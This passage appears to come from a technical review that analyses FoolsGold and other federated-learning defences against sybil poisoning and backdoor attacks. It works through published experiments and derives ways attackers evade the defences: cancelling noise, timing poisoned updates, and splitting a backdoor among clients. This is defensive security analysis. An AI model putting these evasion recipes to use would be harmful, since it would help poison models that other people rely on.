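| Dataset | Sybils | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | – | 92% |
| MNIST | 1 | 23% | 74% |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| MNIST | 990 | 0.1% | 91% |
| VGGFace2 | 0 | – | 78% |
| VGGFace2 | 1 | 44% | 62% |
| VGGFace2 | 5 | 0.1% | 78% |

With no attacker, FoolsGold did not reduce accuracy compared with plain averaging, which reached 91% on the digits and 75% on the faces. The most striking test had 990 sybils and ten honest clients, a setting where no rule that needs an honest majority could work. It was no harder for FoolsGold than the test with five sybils, because a single near-copy is enough to make a sybil lose its weight, and here each sybil had 989.

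Fung and colleagues also ran several attacks at once. On the digits, faces and reviews, they used five groups of five sybils, with each group targeting a different pair of classes. Sybils from different groups need not resemble each other, but each sybil still has four partners in its own group, and FoolsGold looks only at a client's closest match. On the network data, the sybils labelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. (It is unclear whether each kind had one sybil or five, because the list of scenarios gives five sybils in all but a later passage mentions five sets of them.) FoolsGold stopped these combined attacks too, and the average attack success rate in the network test was 0.57%.

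The choice of digits made little difference. Fung and colleagues had five sybils attack each of the 90 possible pairs, and the highest attack success rate was 2%, for 2s labelled as 8s. Some of that may be ordinary error, since a one-layer classifier will confuse a few 2s with 8s even without an attack.

Sybils can also try to look less alike by changing their data. In another 2018 test, 20% to 80% of each sybil's examples were part of the main attack. The rest were either correctly labelled digits or part of a second attack, 4s labelled as 9s. The attack success rate never rose above 0.3%. Fung and colleagues attributed this to the update history, although they wrote in a later revision that the history was switched off in every test except the one that evaluated it.

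They then varied the batch size from 1 to 100 examples. The attack success rate stayed at or near zero on the digits and the network traffic, but reached 4.76% on the reviews when every client trained on one review at a time. The review model has 10,000 input features, and updates from two reviews have little in common unless the reviews share words.

### Comparison with other defenses

Fung and colleagues compared their method with robust aggregation using the ten clients that each held a single digit, and raised the number of sybils from zero to nine. They told Multi-Krum the true number of sybils, which an operator would not know, and tested the trimmed mean with 10% and 20% of values cut from each end. The sybils either labelled 1s as 7s or planted the white-pixel backdoor. In the backdoor attack, each sybil held a random sample of all the digits.

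Plain averaging again failed against label flipping once there were two sybils. Multi-Krum did especially badly, and the median and the trimmed mean also failed as sybils were added. FoolsGold resisted nine sybils in both attacks and did worst against one.

Giving Multi-Krum the number of sybils did not help. In the idealized version of the digit experiment, with ten honest clients and $f$ identical sybils, Multi-Krum sums each update's distances to its $n-f-2 = 8$ nearest neighbors, whatever $f$ is. With nine sybils, each has eight exact copies, so its sum is zero. Multi-Krum then removes the nine updates with the highest sums, all of them honest, and averages the nine sybil updates with the one remaining honest update.

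The way the data was split also put the median and the trimmed mean at a disadvantage. The one-layer classifier has separate parameters for each digit's score. Only the client with the 1s pushes the parameters for "1" up, while the other nine clients push them down. The median therefore moves them down, and the trimmed mean discards the highest value, which comes from the client with the 1s. Both rules would struggle to learn the digits from this split even without an attacker. Fung and colleagues compared attack success rates in this test but did not report each model's accuracy.

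In the first 2018 version of their paper, Fung and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum on IID honest data, the more favorable case it was designed for, with $f$ fixed at 2. They report that it still failed once sybils exceeded 33%. FoolsGold's advantage is therefore clearest when sybils are numerous or when few honest clients hold the class under attack. The tests do not show that FoolsGold is better against a small minority of attackers among honest clients with similar data.

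The same version reports a test of RONI (Reject on Negative Influence), which requires the server to have its own labelled data. The server applies each update to the model and rejects it if accuracy on those data falls. With 10,000 test digits and five sybils among fifteen clients, RONI gave a negative score to every client except the honest one with the 1s. An honest client with only 3s makes the model worse at other digits, so RONI could not tell it from a sybil.

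That first version included no backdoors. Fung and colleagues had argued that an attacker doesn't need sybils to plant a backdoor, because few, if any, honest clients hold data that oppose it. This is a fair point, and it makes FoolsGold's weakness against a single attacker more serious for backdoors than for label flipping.

### When clients share data

Honest clients with one class each are an extreme case, so Fung and colleagues varied how much the clients' data overlapped. Each test had ten honest clients and five sybils, and they ran the tests on both the digits and the faces. The shared proportion of a client's data was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A client at 0% held a single class, and one at 100% held an even sample of all ten. The researchers set this proportion separately for honest clients and sybils, giving 25 combinations per dataset. To make a sybil, they took an honest client whose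 own class was 0 and changed all its 0 labels to 1.

They report that the attack success rate stayed below 1% in every combination, though one cell in their grid for the face data shows 1.2%. They conclude that an attacker can't get past FoolsGold by changing the mix of the sybils' data.

A fifth of the grid is weak evidence for this, because the sybils there would probably have lost without any defense. Let $s$ be the sybils' shared proportion. A tenth of the shared part belongs to class 0, so the fraction of a sybil's data that carries the attack is

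$$(1-s) + 0.1s = 1 - 0.9s$$

Five sybils together hold $5(1-0.9s)$ clients' worth of mislabelled examples. The honest clients together always hold one client's worth of class 0, whether one of them has it all or ten have a tenth each. The sybils therefore outweigh the honest clients five to one at $s=0$ and about 1.6 to one at $s=0.75$, but have only half their weight at $s=1$. Fung and colleagues did not run the grid with plain averaging, so the effect of FoolsGold cannot be separated from that of being outvoted in these five combinations.

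More generally, the grid measures only whether the attack worked. A defense that ignored half the honest clients along with the sybils could still score zero in every cell. The honest clients at 100% have the most similar data, so a similarity-based defense could harm them most, but the grid doesn't include accuracy for them.

The first 2018 version did measure accuracy, in a test with five sybils. Fung and colleagues gave each client its own class plus some of its neighbors' classes, increasing the overlap in steps of 10%. As the overlap grew, accuracy fell on all three datasets, because honest clients that shared a class sent similar updates and the defense gave them less weight. With complete overlap, accuracy was good again on the digits and the reviews but very poor on the network traffic. The attack on the network traffic also succeeded at overlaps of 60% and 80%. The researchers attributed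 this to the dataset having only 41 input features, which leaves less room for updates from the same class to differ. The later versions replaced this test with the grid.

### Removing one part at a time

Fung and colleagues removed the update history, pardoning and the logit from FoolsGold one at a time to see what each contributes. They tested each removal with a different attack that the missing part should help stop. Each cell gives the result with the part, then without it.

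| Part removed | Attack | Attack success rate | Overall error | Error on the class the attacker aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 sybils, digits | 0.26% → 35.3% | 13.6% → 17.8% | 13.2% → 12.3% |
| Pardoning | 5 attacks at once, network traffic | 0.57% → 0% | 4.1% → 19.8% | 19.7% → 99.9% |
| Logit | 990 sybils, digits | 0.18% → 92.9% | 15.6% → 47.3% | 17.1% → 19.1% |

The papers call the last column the error on the "target class" but don't define that term. It must mean the class the attacker wants the model to choose, here the 7s and the normal traffic. Without the logit, the model classified 92.9% of 1s as 7s, so its error on the 1s cannot have been 19.1%.

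The history test used sybils with 80% poisoned data and a batch size of 1, which makes single updates very noisy. This test is the clearest evidence that adding up updates across rounds matters. It also suggests that the defense would have done worse in the main tests, which ran without the history, if the sybils had used small batches.

The logit made the largest difference. Without it, the 990 sybils' remaining weight overwhelmed the ten honest clients. Even with it, the overall error was 15.6%, which means an accuracy of about 84%, compared with 91% for the same attack in the 2020 talk. The component tests presumably used the update history, but Fung and colleagues don't explain the gap.

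Removing pardoning lowered the attack success rate from 0.57% to zero, but the model then misclassified 99.9% of normal traffic. Normal traffic makes up about a fifth of the data, so these mistakes account for nearly all of the 19.8% overall error. FoolsGold had evidently cut off the honest client that held the normal traffic. The sybils labeled all their examples "normal", so that client's updates resembled theirs. Pardoning partly prevented this, though the model still misclassified a fifth of normal traffic.

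Fung and colleagues expected the main victim to be an honest client with the targeted class, but in these figures it appears to be the client whose data really has the label that the sybils falsely apply.

### Why a lone attacker escapes

A lone attacker has no partner to resemble, so it looks to the server like a client with unusual data. If the honest clients have similar data, the attacker may even look the least suspicious, and rescaling would then favor it over them.

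The attacker can also do damage when it resembles an honest client. In the test with a single backdoor attacker, Fung and colleagues found an attack success rate of zero but an accuracy below 80%, because the model rarely recognized 7s. The attacker had labelled all its images as 7s, so its closest match was presumably the honest client with the real 7s. Pardoning doesn't protect two clients that are each other's closest match, so FoolsGold removes the honest client along with the attacker.

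Something similar may explain the low accuracy in the label-flipping test. With plain averaging, one attacker turned 35.9% of 1s into 7s, and accuracy over all ten digits works out to about 86%. FoolsGold lowered the attack success rate to 23%, but it also lowered accuracy to 74%, 18 points below its result without an attack. The 1s are about 11% of the test images, so the attack itself accounts for less than three of those points. FoolsGold probably lost most of the rest by giving honest clients too little weight. The researchers saw this directly in the network traffic test, where FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client when there was one attacker.

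As a remedy, they ran FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum, setting $f=1$ so that Multi-Krum removes one update per round. They tested the pair on the digits against five sybils and a lone attacker at the same time. In every round, the lone attacker sent the whole vector from the current model to the model it wanted.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.10% | 69.9% |
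| Multi-Krum | 98.2% | 77.8% |
| Both | 0.21% | 91.6% |

Multi-Krum removed the lone attacker, FoolsGold removed the sybils, and neither interfered with the other. Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold alone failed to detect the lone attacker, yet the attack success rate against it was the lowest of the three. The failure shows only in the accuracy, and they do not explain why an attacker with full influence would miss its goal and damage the rest of the model.

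This attack was easy for the combination to catch, because a vector that goes all the way to the attacker's model is likely to be much longer than an honest update, and Multi-Krum, which measures distance, would readily pick it out. A lone attacker that sends updates of ordinary length would be harder to find. Multi-Krum with $f=1$ also removes an update in every round, even when there is no attacker. In Fung and colleagues' earlier test of Multi-Krum alone, where each client held a different class, removing one honest client removed a whole class from training. They did not report how the combination performs without an attack. The combination also requires the operator to guess the number of attackers again, though only those who act alone.

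### From "all scenarios" to a list of gaps

The results in the 2018 text do not support its conclusion that FoolsGold outperformed earlier work "across all scenarios". FoolsGold did poorly against one attacker, and the researchers had already designed an attack that could defeat it, with enough sybils, by timing the poisoned updates.

By 2020, Fung and colleagues made a narrower claim for FoolsGold. They wrote that it was better than existing defenses against several types of poisoning, and they presented it as a defense against only one kind of sybil, clones that stay in the training. They listed three strategies that it does not handle well: sybils that time their updates, sybils that add coordinated noise, and distributed backdoors, in which each sybil plants a different part of the trigger. They had tested the first two but not the distributed backdoor, which came from other researchers.

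The 2020 paper also introduced training inflation, an attack meant to waste honest clients' computing time rather than change the model's answers. Sybils keep the model from meeting the server's rule for when to stop training, such as when the error no longer falls. Five sybils could keep ten honest clients training for as long as the sybils liked, under both plain averaging and Multi-Krum with $f=2$. Fung and colleagues did not report testing FoolsGold against this attack.

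## What happens when sybils add noise or choose when to attack?

In most of Fung and colleagues' tests, the sybils sent whatever updates their training produced. An attacker controls every number its sybils send, so one who knows that the server runs FoolsGold can add noise to make the sybils look unrelated, or withhold poisoned updates whenever the sybils start to look alike. Either method can defeat FoolsGold. With enough noise, FoolsGold excludes the honest clients instead and leaves the sybils in control of the model.

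### Independent noise

In the simplest disguise, all the sybils start from the same vector $v$ and each adds its own noise. Sybil $s$ sends

$$x_s = v + \sigma e_s$$

where $e_s$ is a random vector with the same expected length as $v$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The noise vectors of two sybils point in unrelated directions, so they add almost nothing to the dot product, which stays near $\lVert v\rVert^2$. But they do lengthen each update, to a squared length of about $(1+\sigma^2)\lVert v\rVert^2$. The expected cosine between two sybils is therefore about

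$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The similarity between two sybils' updates is 0.99 for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.92 for $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.50 for $\sigma = 1$. A little noise barely lowers it, and sybils need about as much noise as signal to make their updates much less alike.

FoolsGold compares update histories, so it also matters whether sybils draw new noise every round. If they do, the noise partly averages out, and the cosine between two sybils' histories rises to $1/(1+\sigma^2/T)$ after $T$ rounds. If each sybil reuses the same noise, its history is $T x_s$, which points in the same direction as $x_s$, so the cosine does not change with $T$. The table shows the cosine in both cases for $\sigma = 1$.

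| Rounds of attack | New noise every round | Same noise every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the sybils drew new noise each round, the noise would have to be ten times as long as $v$ to keep the cosine at 0.50 for 100 rounds. An informed attacker will therefore give each sybil a fixed offset, which is no easier to detect with a longer history.

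A fixed offset also accumulates in the model. With five sybils and $\sigma = 1$, the average of their offsets is still about 45% as long as $v$. This is a problem for an attacker who wants the model to keep working on most inputs, but not for one who only wants to ruin it.

### Noisy sybils among ten hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues tested this kind of noise in their hospital experiment. They took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one hospital system, and divided them among ten simulated hospitals using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In one split, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest had 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. The hospitals trained a small neural network with 4,225 parameters for 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round.

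Either 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils joined in round 10, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. Each sybil declared a dataset of average size. Each result is an average over three to five runs. The table shows the AUC with ten sybils, which were half of the participants.

| Rule | Identical sybils | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 1$ | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
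| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.893 | failed | 0.892 |

FoolsGold was the only rule that withstood both identical sybils and label flippers at this share. Fifteen identical sybils did no more harm than ten. With five label flippers, a third of the participants, FoolsGold reached 0.893. Krum (0.889), the median (0.883) and the trimmed mean (0.879) did nearly as well, while plain averaging fell to 0.741.

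The researchers also tried norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than the median length in that round. It worked well against oversized random vectors as long as they did not determine the median. The AUC was 0.880 with ten identical sybils but 0.435 with 15. Clipping did not help against label flippers, whose updates had normal lengths. With ten of them, the AUC was 0.202, slightly worse than the 0.250 with plain averaging.

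Noise affected Krum and FoolsGold in opposite ways. Krum selects from the tightest cluster, and identical sybils have no distance between them. But the sybils' vectors were about 65 units long, if each of the 4,225 parameters has a variance of 1, so even at $\sigma = 0.1$ two of them were about 9 units apart. That was evidently farther than the hospitals were from one another, so Krum again chose a hospital. The median needed more noise to recover. At $\sigma = 1$, some of the sybils' values probably fell on the other side of the hospitals' values, so the sybils no longer all pulled the median in the same direction.

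FoolsGold withstood noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $0.3$ but failed at $\sigma = 1$, even with only five sybils. The sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can pick the noise level that defeats it. This is one reason Tertulino and colleagues recommend also checking hospitals' identities.

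The rescaling step explains how the hospitals could lose all their weight. At a cosine of 0.50, a sybil's provisional weight is 0.50. If that is the largest in the round, FoolsGold doubles every client's value. Ignoring pardoning, a hospital's weight then starts to fall when its cosine with its closest match exceeds 0.69, and reaches zero at 0.81. The hospitals' updates were similar from the start because they shared a clinical signal. They probably became more similar once the sybils had damaged the model, because all ten hospitals were then trying to correct the same errors. This would explain why the sybils took 16 rounds to gain full control.

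Tertulino and colleagues do not say whether the sybils drew new noise in every round. They write the noise as $\varepsilon_s$, with an index for the sybil but none for the round, which suggests that each sybil kept the same noise throughout. The outcome fits this reading. With new noise each round around a constant $v$, the cosine between two sybils' histories would have risen to about 0.94 after 16 rounds, and the sybils should have become easier for FoolsGold to detect over time. This evidence is not conclusive, because the sybils sent whole models, and their updates therefore also depended on the current shared model, which the attack was changing.

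This failure is weaker evidence about targeted poisoning, the attack FoolsGold was built to stop, than the AUC suggests. The noisy sybils aimed only to cause damage, and adding noise to a random vector gives another random vector that is just as harmful. A sybil that tries to get one kind of patient misclassified while leaving everything else alone cannot add noise as freely.

The sybils' vectors were also far longer than honest updates, which puts them outside FoolsGold's threat model. Tertulino and colleagues did not combine FoolsGold with clipping, which limits the length of each update. Clipping would not have changed any cosines, so FoolsGold might still have favored the sybils, but each sybil would have done much less damage per round.

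Tertulino and colleagues left out the weighting of important parameters, but including it would probably not have made the sybils look much more similar. The sybils' noise covered the whole model, so the expected cosine similarity between two of them is about 0.50 on any selection of parameters. The weighting might have changed how similar the hospitals looked to one another, but nobody measured that.

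### Noise that cancels

A targeted attacker needs a disguise that doesn't spoil the model. Fung and colleagues designed one themselves. Suppose two sybils both want to send the poisoned update $a$. The attacker draws a noise vector $z$, and the sybils send

$$x_1 = a + z, \qquad x_2 = a - z$$

Their sum is still $2a$, so if the server gives both the same weight, the noise disappears from the model. But the server compares the updates before it adds them up. If $z$ is at a right angle to $a$, their cosine is

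$$\cos(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert z\rVert^2}$$

The cosine is zero when $z$ is as long as $a$, and negative when $z$ is longer. If $z$ is twice as long as $a$, the cosine is -0.6, so the two sybils look less alike than most honest clients would.

For larger groups, Fung and colleagues suggest using several noise vectors at right angles to each other, together with their negatives. They point out that the cosine between any two of these vectors is 0 or -1, but the cosine between the updates is higher because each update also contains $a$. For example, if two sybils send $a + z_1$ and $a + z_2$, where $a$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equally long, the cosine between their updates is 0.50, the same as with independent noise. FoolsGold uses each client's closest match, so a group of four needs longer noise than a pair does. With noise three times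 as long as $a$, the cosine falls to 0.10.

The attacker can arrange the noise more efficiently by choosing $S$ noise vectors that add up to zero and point as far away from each other as possible. All $S$ updates are then at right angles to one another if each noise vector is $\sqrt{S-1}$ times as long as $a$, which is twice as long for five sybils and three times as long for ten.

Fung and colleagues propose comparing update histories to detect sybils that vary their updates. This comparison helps if the noise changes from round to round. But if one of two sybils always adds $z$ and the other always subtracts it, their histories are as dissimilar as their single updates.

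### Comparing only the important parameters

FoolsGold defends against cancelling noise by filtering for important parameters, so the server largely ignores noise in unimportant ones, such as those for black edge pixels.

In a test on the digits, Fung and colleagues varied the share of parameters that the server compared, from all 7,840 down to 8. The attack succeeded when the server compared all of them, but its success rate was close to zero when the server compared fewer than 10%. At 1%, or about 78 parameters, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also appeared to be colluding.

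An operator who uses a hard cut-off therefore has to choose a setting between the two. This range comes from one simple model and one dataset. The soft version of the filter doesn't require this choice and did about as well as the best hard cut-off.

However, the filter only stops noise in unimportant parameters, and sybils can add cancelling noise to important ones too. If the sybils get equal weights, the noise vanishes from the sum wherever the attacker puts it. The attacker also receives the shared model every round, so it can see which parameters are large and estimate which ones the server compares. It could then put the noise in important parameters that the attack doesn't need, such as those that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Fung and colleagues do not report a test with noise in such parameters.

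This version of the attack would be more fragile. If the server selects clients at random and picks the sybil that adds $z$ but not the one that subtracts it, the noise enters the model and reduces its accuracy on digits the attacker wanted to leave alone. The damage would partly even out over many rounds, but someone might notice it. The attack works best when every client takes part in every round, as in Fung and colleagues' tests.

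### More noise, faster poisoning

In *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues tested how much noise a targeted attack needs. They used the same one-layer digit classifier as Fung and colleagues, with 40 clients that had IID data. Of these clients, 4 to 20 were sybils that labelled 1s as 7s.

Each sybil trained on its mislabelled data, then replaced 10% of the values in its update with noise. The replaced values mattered little to the model, such as those for black pixels at the edge of the image. The sybils worked in groups of four, using two perpendicular noise vectors and their negatives. The researchers multiplied the noise by a scale $N$ and by the average size of the values in that sybil's update. They counted an attack as successful if the final model recognized no 1s.

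Without noise, FoolsGold stopped the attack. The table shows the results for twelve sybils as noise increased, with 20 runs at each level. The last column gives the average number of rounds before the model could no longer recognize any 1s.

| Noise scale $N$ | Successful attacks | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 168 |
| 90 | 95% | 115 |
| 100 | 100% | 53 |
| 110 | 100% | 36 |

At $N = 10$ the attack still failed. Larger groups of sybils needed less noise. The model's accuracy on 7s also dropped noticeably, but its accuracy on the other digits was unaffected, so the attack remained targeted.

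All 28 honest clients had correctly labelled 1s. With equal weights they would have outvoted the twelve sybils, so the attack needed FoolsGold to penalize the honest clients as well as spare the sybils. Siriwardhana and colleagues explain that this happened because honest clients with IID data resemble each other, and next to sybils with extreme noise they became the most similar clients in the group. Plain averaging would probably have done better in this case.

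FoolsGold's filter might have stopped the attack, since it discounts the kind of parameter that held the noise. Siriwardhana and colleagues apparently ran FoolsGold without the filter. They argue that a filter would not be enough because an attacker can also add noise to important parameters, though they concede that this would weaken the attack somewhat. They also argue that the server needs its own data to find the important parameters, but FoolsGold needs none because it finds them from the shared model.

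Their remedy is for the server to check the size of the updates before comparing their similarity. In each round, the server computes the average size of the values in each client's update and uses it to sort the clients into two groups. It then divides the higher group's average by the lower group's. If the ratio exceeds a threshold $K$, the server discards the group with the larger updates. Otherwise it runs FoolsGold as usual.

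With twelve sybils and noise scales from 80 to 120, this stopped every attack when $K$ was between 1 and 1.5. At $N = 100$, it stopped 60% of attacks with $K = 1.7$ and only 5% with $K = 2$. A threshold that is too low can slow training. When the sybils flipped labels without adding noise, training took 107 rounds at $K = 1.1$, compared with 68 for FoolsGold alone. The researchers suggest that the server was switching between the two methods. They conclude that $K$ should change from round to round but leave how to change it for future work.

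The sybils' updates were closer in size to the honest ones than the description of the attack implies. At $N = 100$, the noise should make the average value in a sybil's update about nine times larger, yet a threshold of 2 was usually too high to catch it. Either the sybils' updates were much smaller than the honest ones before the noise was added, or the simulation scaled the noise differently from the description.

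An attacker could also shrink the whole update, noise and poison together, to the size of an honest one. The cosine similarities would not change, so FoolsGold would still penalize the honest clients. The poison would be weaker, but once the honest clients had lost their weight, their updates would no longer offset it. Siriwardhana and colleagues did not test this.

### Poisoning only when it is safe

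Sybils can also exploit FoolsGold's memory. Fung and colleagues devised a timing attack in which the sybils record their own update histories and calculate how similar these are, as the server does. In each round, a sybil sends its poisoned update if its highest similarity to another sybil is at or below a limit $M$ set by the attacker. Otherwise, it sends only noise.

A lower limit makes the sybils harder to detect, but they poison less often. If they poison in a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needs four sybils to match one honest client that pushes the other way in every round.

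Fung and colleagues tried this on the digits with two sybils that also used cancelling noise. FoolsGold used the soft filter, its best defense against that noise. When $M$ was above 0.27, FoolsGold detected the sybils and removed their influence. Below that, the sybils could escape detection, but the attacker needed more of them. At $M = 0.01$, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client with data on the class under attack. With plain averaging, the attacker only has to outnumber those clients.

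The figure of ten comes from how often two sybils were able to send poison, not from a test with ten sybils. Ten sybils would probably find it harder to stay below the limit, because each would have to differ from nine others instead of one, and the noise has to be longer in larger groups.

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that enough sybils with a low enough limit, $M$, can defeat FoolsGold, but they stress that $M$ is hard to choose. It depends on the number of honest clients, their data and the server's filter, none of which the attacker knows. Choosing $M$ may be easier than they suggest, because the attacker receives the shared model in every round and can test it on a few of its own images. If the model is not classifying 1s as 7s, the attacker can add sybils or change $M$ and try again.

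To counter this, they propose making the comparison less predictable. The server could build each history from a random selection of past updates, or compare random subsets of the parameters. Sampling past rounds might expose sybils that rely on harmless rounds to dilute the poisoned ones. Random subsets of parameters would not help much against a fixed offset spread evenly over the model, because the sybils look about equally different on any subset.

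Another possible defense is to require a minimum similarity, so that the server rejects updates that don't resemble any others. This would make extreme noise risky for the sybils, but it would also penalize honest clients with rare data, the kind of client FoolsGold was meant to protect.

### Does a disguise have to weaken the attack?

Fung and colleagues argue that sybils face a trade-off, because the less similar their updates are, the less they serve the attacker's goal. The timing attack supports this, since sybils don't poison the model in rounds when they send harmless noise. The evidence on added noise contradicts it. Noise that cancels out leaves the sum of the sybils' updates unchanged, and it defeated the unfiltered FoolsGold in Fung and colleagues' own test. In Siriwardhana and colleagues' experiment, more noise made a targeted attack faster and more reliable.

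The trade-off is real if the server limits the length of each update, because noise then takes up room that the poison could have used. How much the attacker loses can be calculated. Suppose $S$ sybils each send an update of length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is $c$. The squared length of their sum has $S$ terms equal to 1 and $S(S-1)$ terms equal to $c$, so the length of the sum is

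$$\sqrt{S + S(S-1)\,c}$$

If the attacker arranges for the noise to cancel, this sum points entirely in the direction of the attack. The table shows the strength of the combined update as a multiple of one full-length update.

| Cosine between sybils | 10 sybils | 100 sybils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.378 | 6.6 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 33 |
| 0 (right angles) | 3.2 | 10 |

The second row uses the similarity below which FoolsGold, with $\kappa = 1$, gives a client full weight even without rescaling. In a large group, sybils at that level keep about 62% of their strength, so the attacker can make up the loss with about 1.6 times as many of them. Completely dissimilar sybils lose much more, since a hundred whose updates are at right angles to each other have only the combined effect of ten identical ones. But sybils don't need to be completely dissimilar to get full weight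 from FoolsGold, and an attacker with an emulator can easily create more of them.

This calculation describes the best case for the attacker. It assumes that all the sybils take part in every round with equal weights, and that they differ as much on the parameters the server compares as on the rest. Random selection of clients can break the first assumption, and the filter can break the second if the noise is in unimportant parameters. So a disguise can weaken a targeted attack, but not necessarily by much. Sybils can also disguise themselves without noise, because they look different from one another when each carries only part of the attack.

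## Does dividing the attack among clients evade detection?

Attackers can make sybils differ without adding noise by dividing a backdoor among them, so that each sybil teaches the model a different part. In the first test, in 2020, the divided attack succeeded on more than 90% of test images under FoolsGold. Later results are mixed. FoolsGold stopped the same kind of attack almost completely in another test, and much of the advantage that researchers had credited to dividing the backdoor came from using more attackers.

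### How parts of one backdoor differ

A trigger for the one-layer digit classifier might consist of four short white bars. One sybil trains on digits that carry only the first bar, all labelled 2. Its update raises the parameters that connect that bar's pixels to the score for 2. Another sybil does the same with the second bar. The two bars' pixels have separate parameters, so these changes add nothing to the dot product of the two updates.

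After training, the attacker uses the whole trigger. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the model's score for 4 is three points higher than its score for 2, and each bar adds one point to the score for 2. One bar doesn't change the model's answer, but four bars change it to 2.

The sybils' updates still have something in common, because every sybil labels its images 2 and so pushes the model towards that answer in general. A longer history only brings the cosine between two sybils closer to a fixed value below 1, as it does for honest clients that share part of their signal. The differences between the sybils' updates are the attack, so the attacker doesn't need them to cancel out, as noise would have to.

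### The distributed backdoor attack

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *DBA* as the distributed backdoor attack. They tested it on MNIST, two collections of small color photographs (CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200), and loan records divided among clients by US state. The image tests had 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of which took part in each round, and four attackers each trained on one piece of the trigger. In the loan test, three attackers each changed two of six fields in a record.

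Xie and colleagues compared the divided attack with a single attacker that trained on the whole trigger. They kept the total number of trigger pixels about the same in both attacks, but not the number of attackers. On MNIST, the divided attack reached a success rate of 91.55% under FoolsGold by round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.91%.

They also published the average weights that FoolsGold gave the attackers.

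| Dataset | Each divided attacker | Their sum | Single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87, 0.26, 0.37, 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.88, 0.87, 0.34, 0.26 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Loans | 0.31, 0.31, 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 |

On MNIST, FoolsGold detected neither attack. The single attacker had full weight but still failed, presumably because nine honest clients outweighed it. Comparing the two success rates therefore means comparing four undetected attackers with one. Still, the four attackers' weights near 1 show that FoolsGold didn't do what a defense against sybils has to do, which is detect that they were working together.

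The defense did better on the photographs, where two or three of the four attackers lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the label the attackers share. The divided attack still beat the single attacker there, they suggest because its attackers had more combined weight. On the loans, both attacks succeeded quickly.

The attackers probably looked different partly because their ordinary training data differed, and not only because each used a different piece of the trigger. On MNIST, 44 of the 64 images in each attacker's batch were ordinary digits with correct labels, and on CIFAR-10, 59 of 64 were ordinary photographs. These images came from non-IID data, so they differed between attackers. On both photo datasets, the divided attack got past FoolsGold more easily when clients' data were less alike. Xie and colleagues did not test four attackers who each used the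 whole trigger, so their results don't show how much of the difference between attackers came from dividing it.

The setup also favored the attack by including all four attackers in every round, making up 40% of the participants. If the server had picked ten of the 100 clients at random, only about 5% of rounds would have included two or more attackers.

### Backdoors in graphs

*More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the divided attack on federated models that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The experiments used three types of model and three datasets, two of molecules and one of artificial graphs. In the main tests, two or three of the five clients were attackers.

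Each attacker generated a small random graph as its trigger, inserted it into a fifth of its training graphs, and relabelled those graphs. For comparison, a single attacker trained on a trigger made up of all these small graphs.

FoolsGold barely affected the divided attack. With two attackers, the attack's success rate rose slightly on the molecules. On the artificial graphs, it stayed the same for one type of model and rose for another, and the second model's accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues think that different small graphs change the structure of the training data in different ways, so the attackers' updates aren't similar.

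FoolsGold made the single attacker more dangerous. On the artificial graphs, the attacker's success rate rose by about 20% with one type of model, and that model's accuracy on clean graphs fell by more than 20%. Xu and colleagues found that FoolsGold gave the attacker more weight than it gave the honest clients. Fung and colleagues had already seen this weakness against lone attackers, and it did a lot of damage with only four honest clients.

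Unlike the pieces of an image trigger, one attacker's small graph in most cases activated the backdoor about as well as the whole trigger did. The attackers had in effect planted several working backdoors with the same wrong label, so each update depended little on the others.

### Separate backdoors for separate attackers

Attackers can also divide the work by giving each sybil a different target. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) studied this in federated contrastive learning, where clients jointly train an encoder on unlabeled images. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features, and other people can later build classifiers on top of it.

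The attacker has no labels to flip, so it manipulates the features. It picks a class that a future classifier will use, such as airplanes, and collects a few pictures of it. It then trains its copy of the encoder to give any image with the trigger nearly the same features as those pictures. Two more loss terms keep the features of clean images and of the airplane pictures close to their original values, so that the encoder otherwise works normally.

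Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, one in which all attackers shared a target and one in which each had its own. Both worked, including with non-IID data, but the version with separate targets was harder to stop with the two existing defenses they tried.

This result would be expected of a similarity test, because attackers pull triggered images towards the same features when they share a target and towards different features when they don't. Unlike the sybils in Fung and colleagues' combined attacks, a sybil with its own target has no partner that resembles it. It is closer to a lone attacker than to a group member, so this result is weaker evidence than DBA's about sybils that share a goal.

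### Training attackers to stay apart

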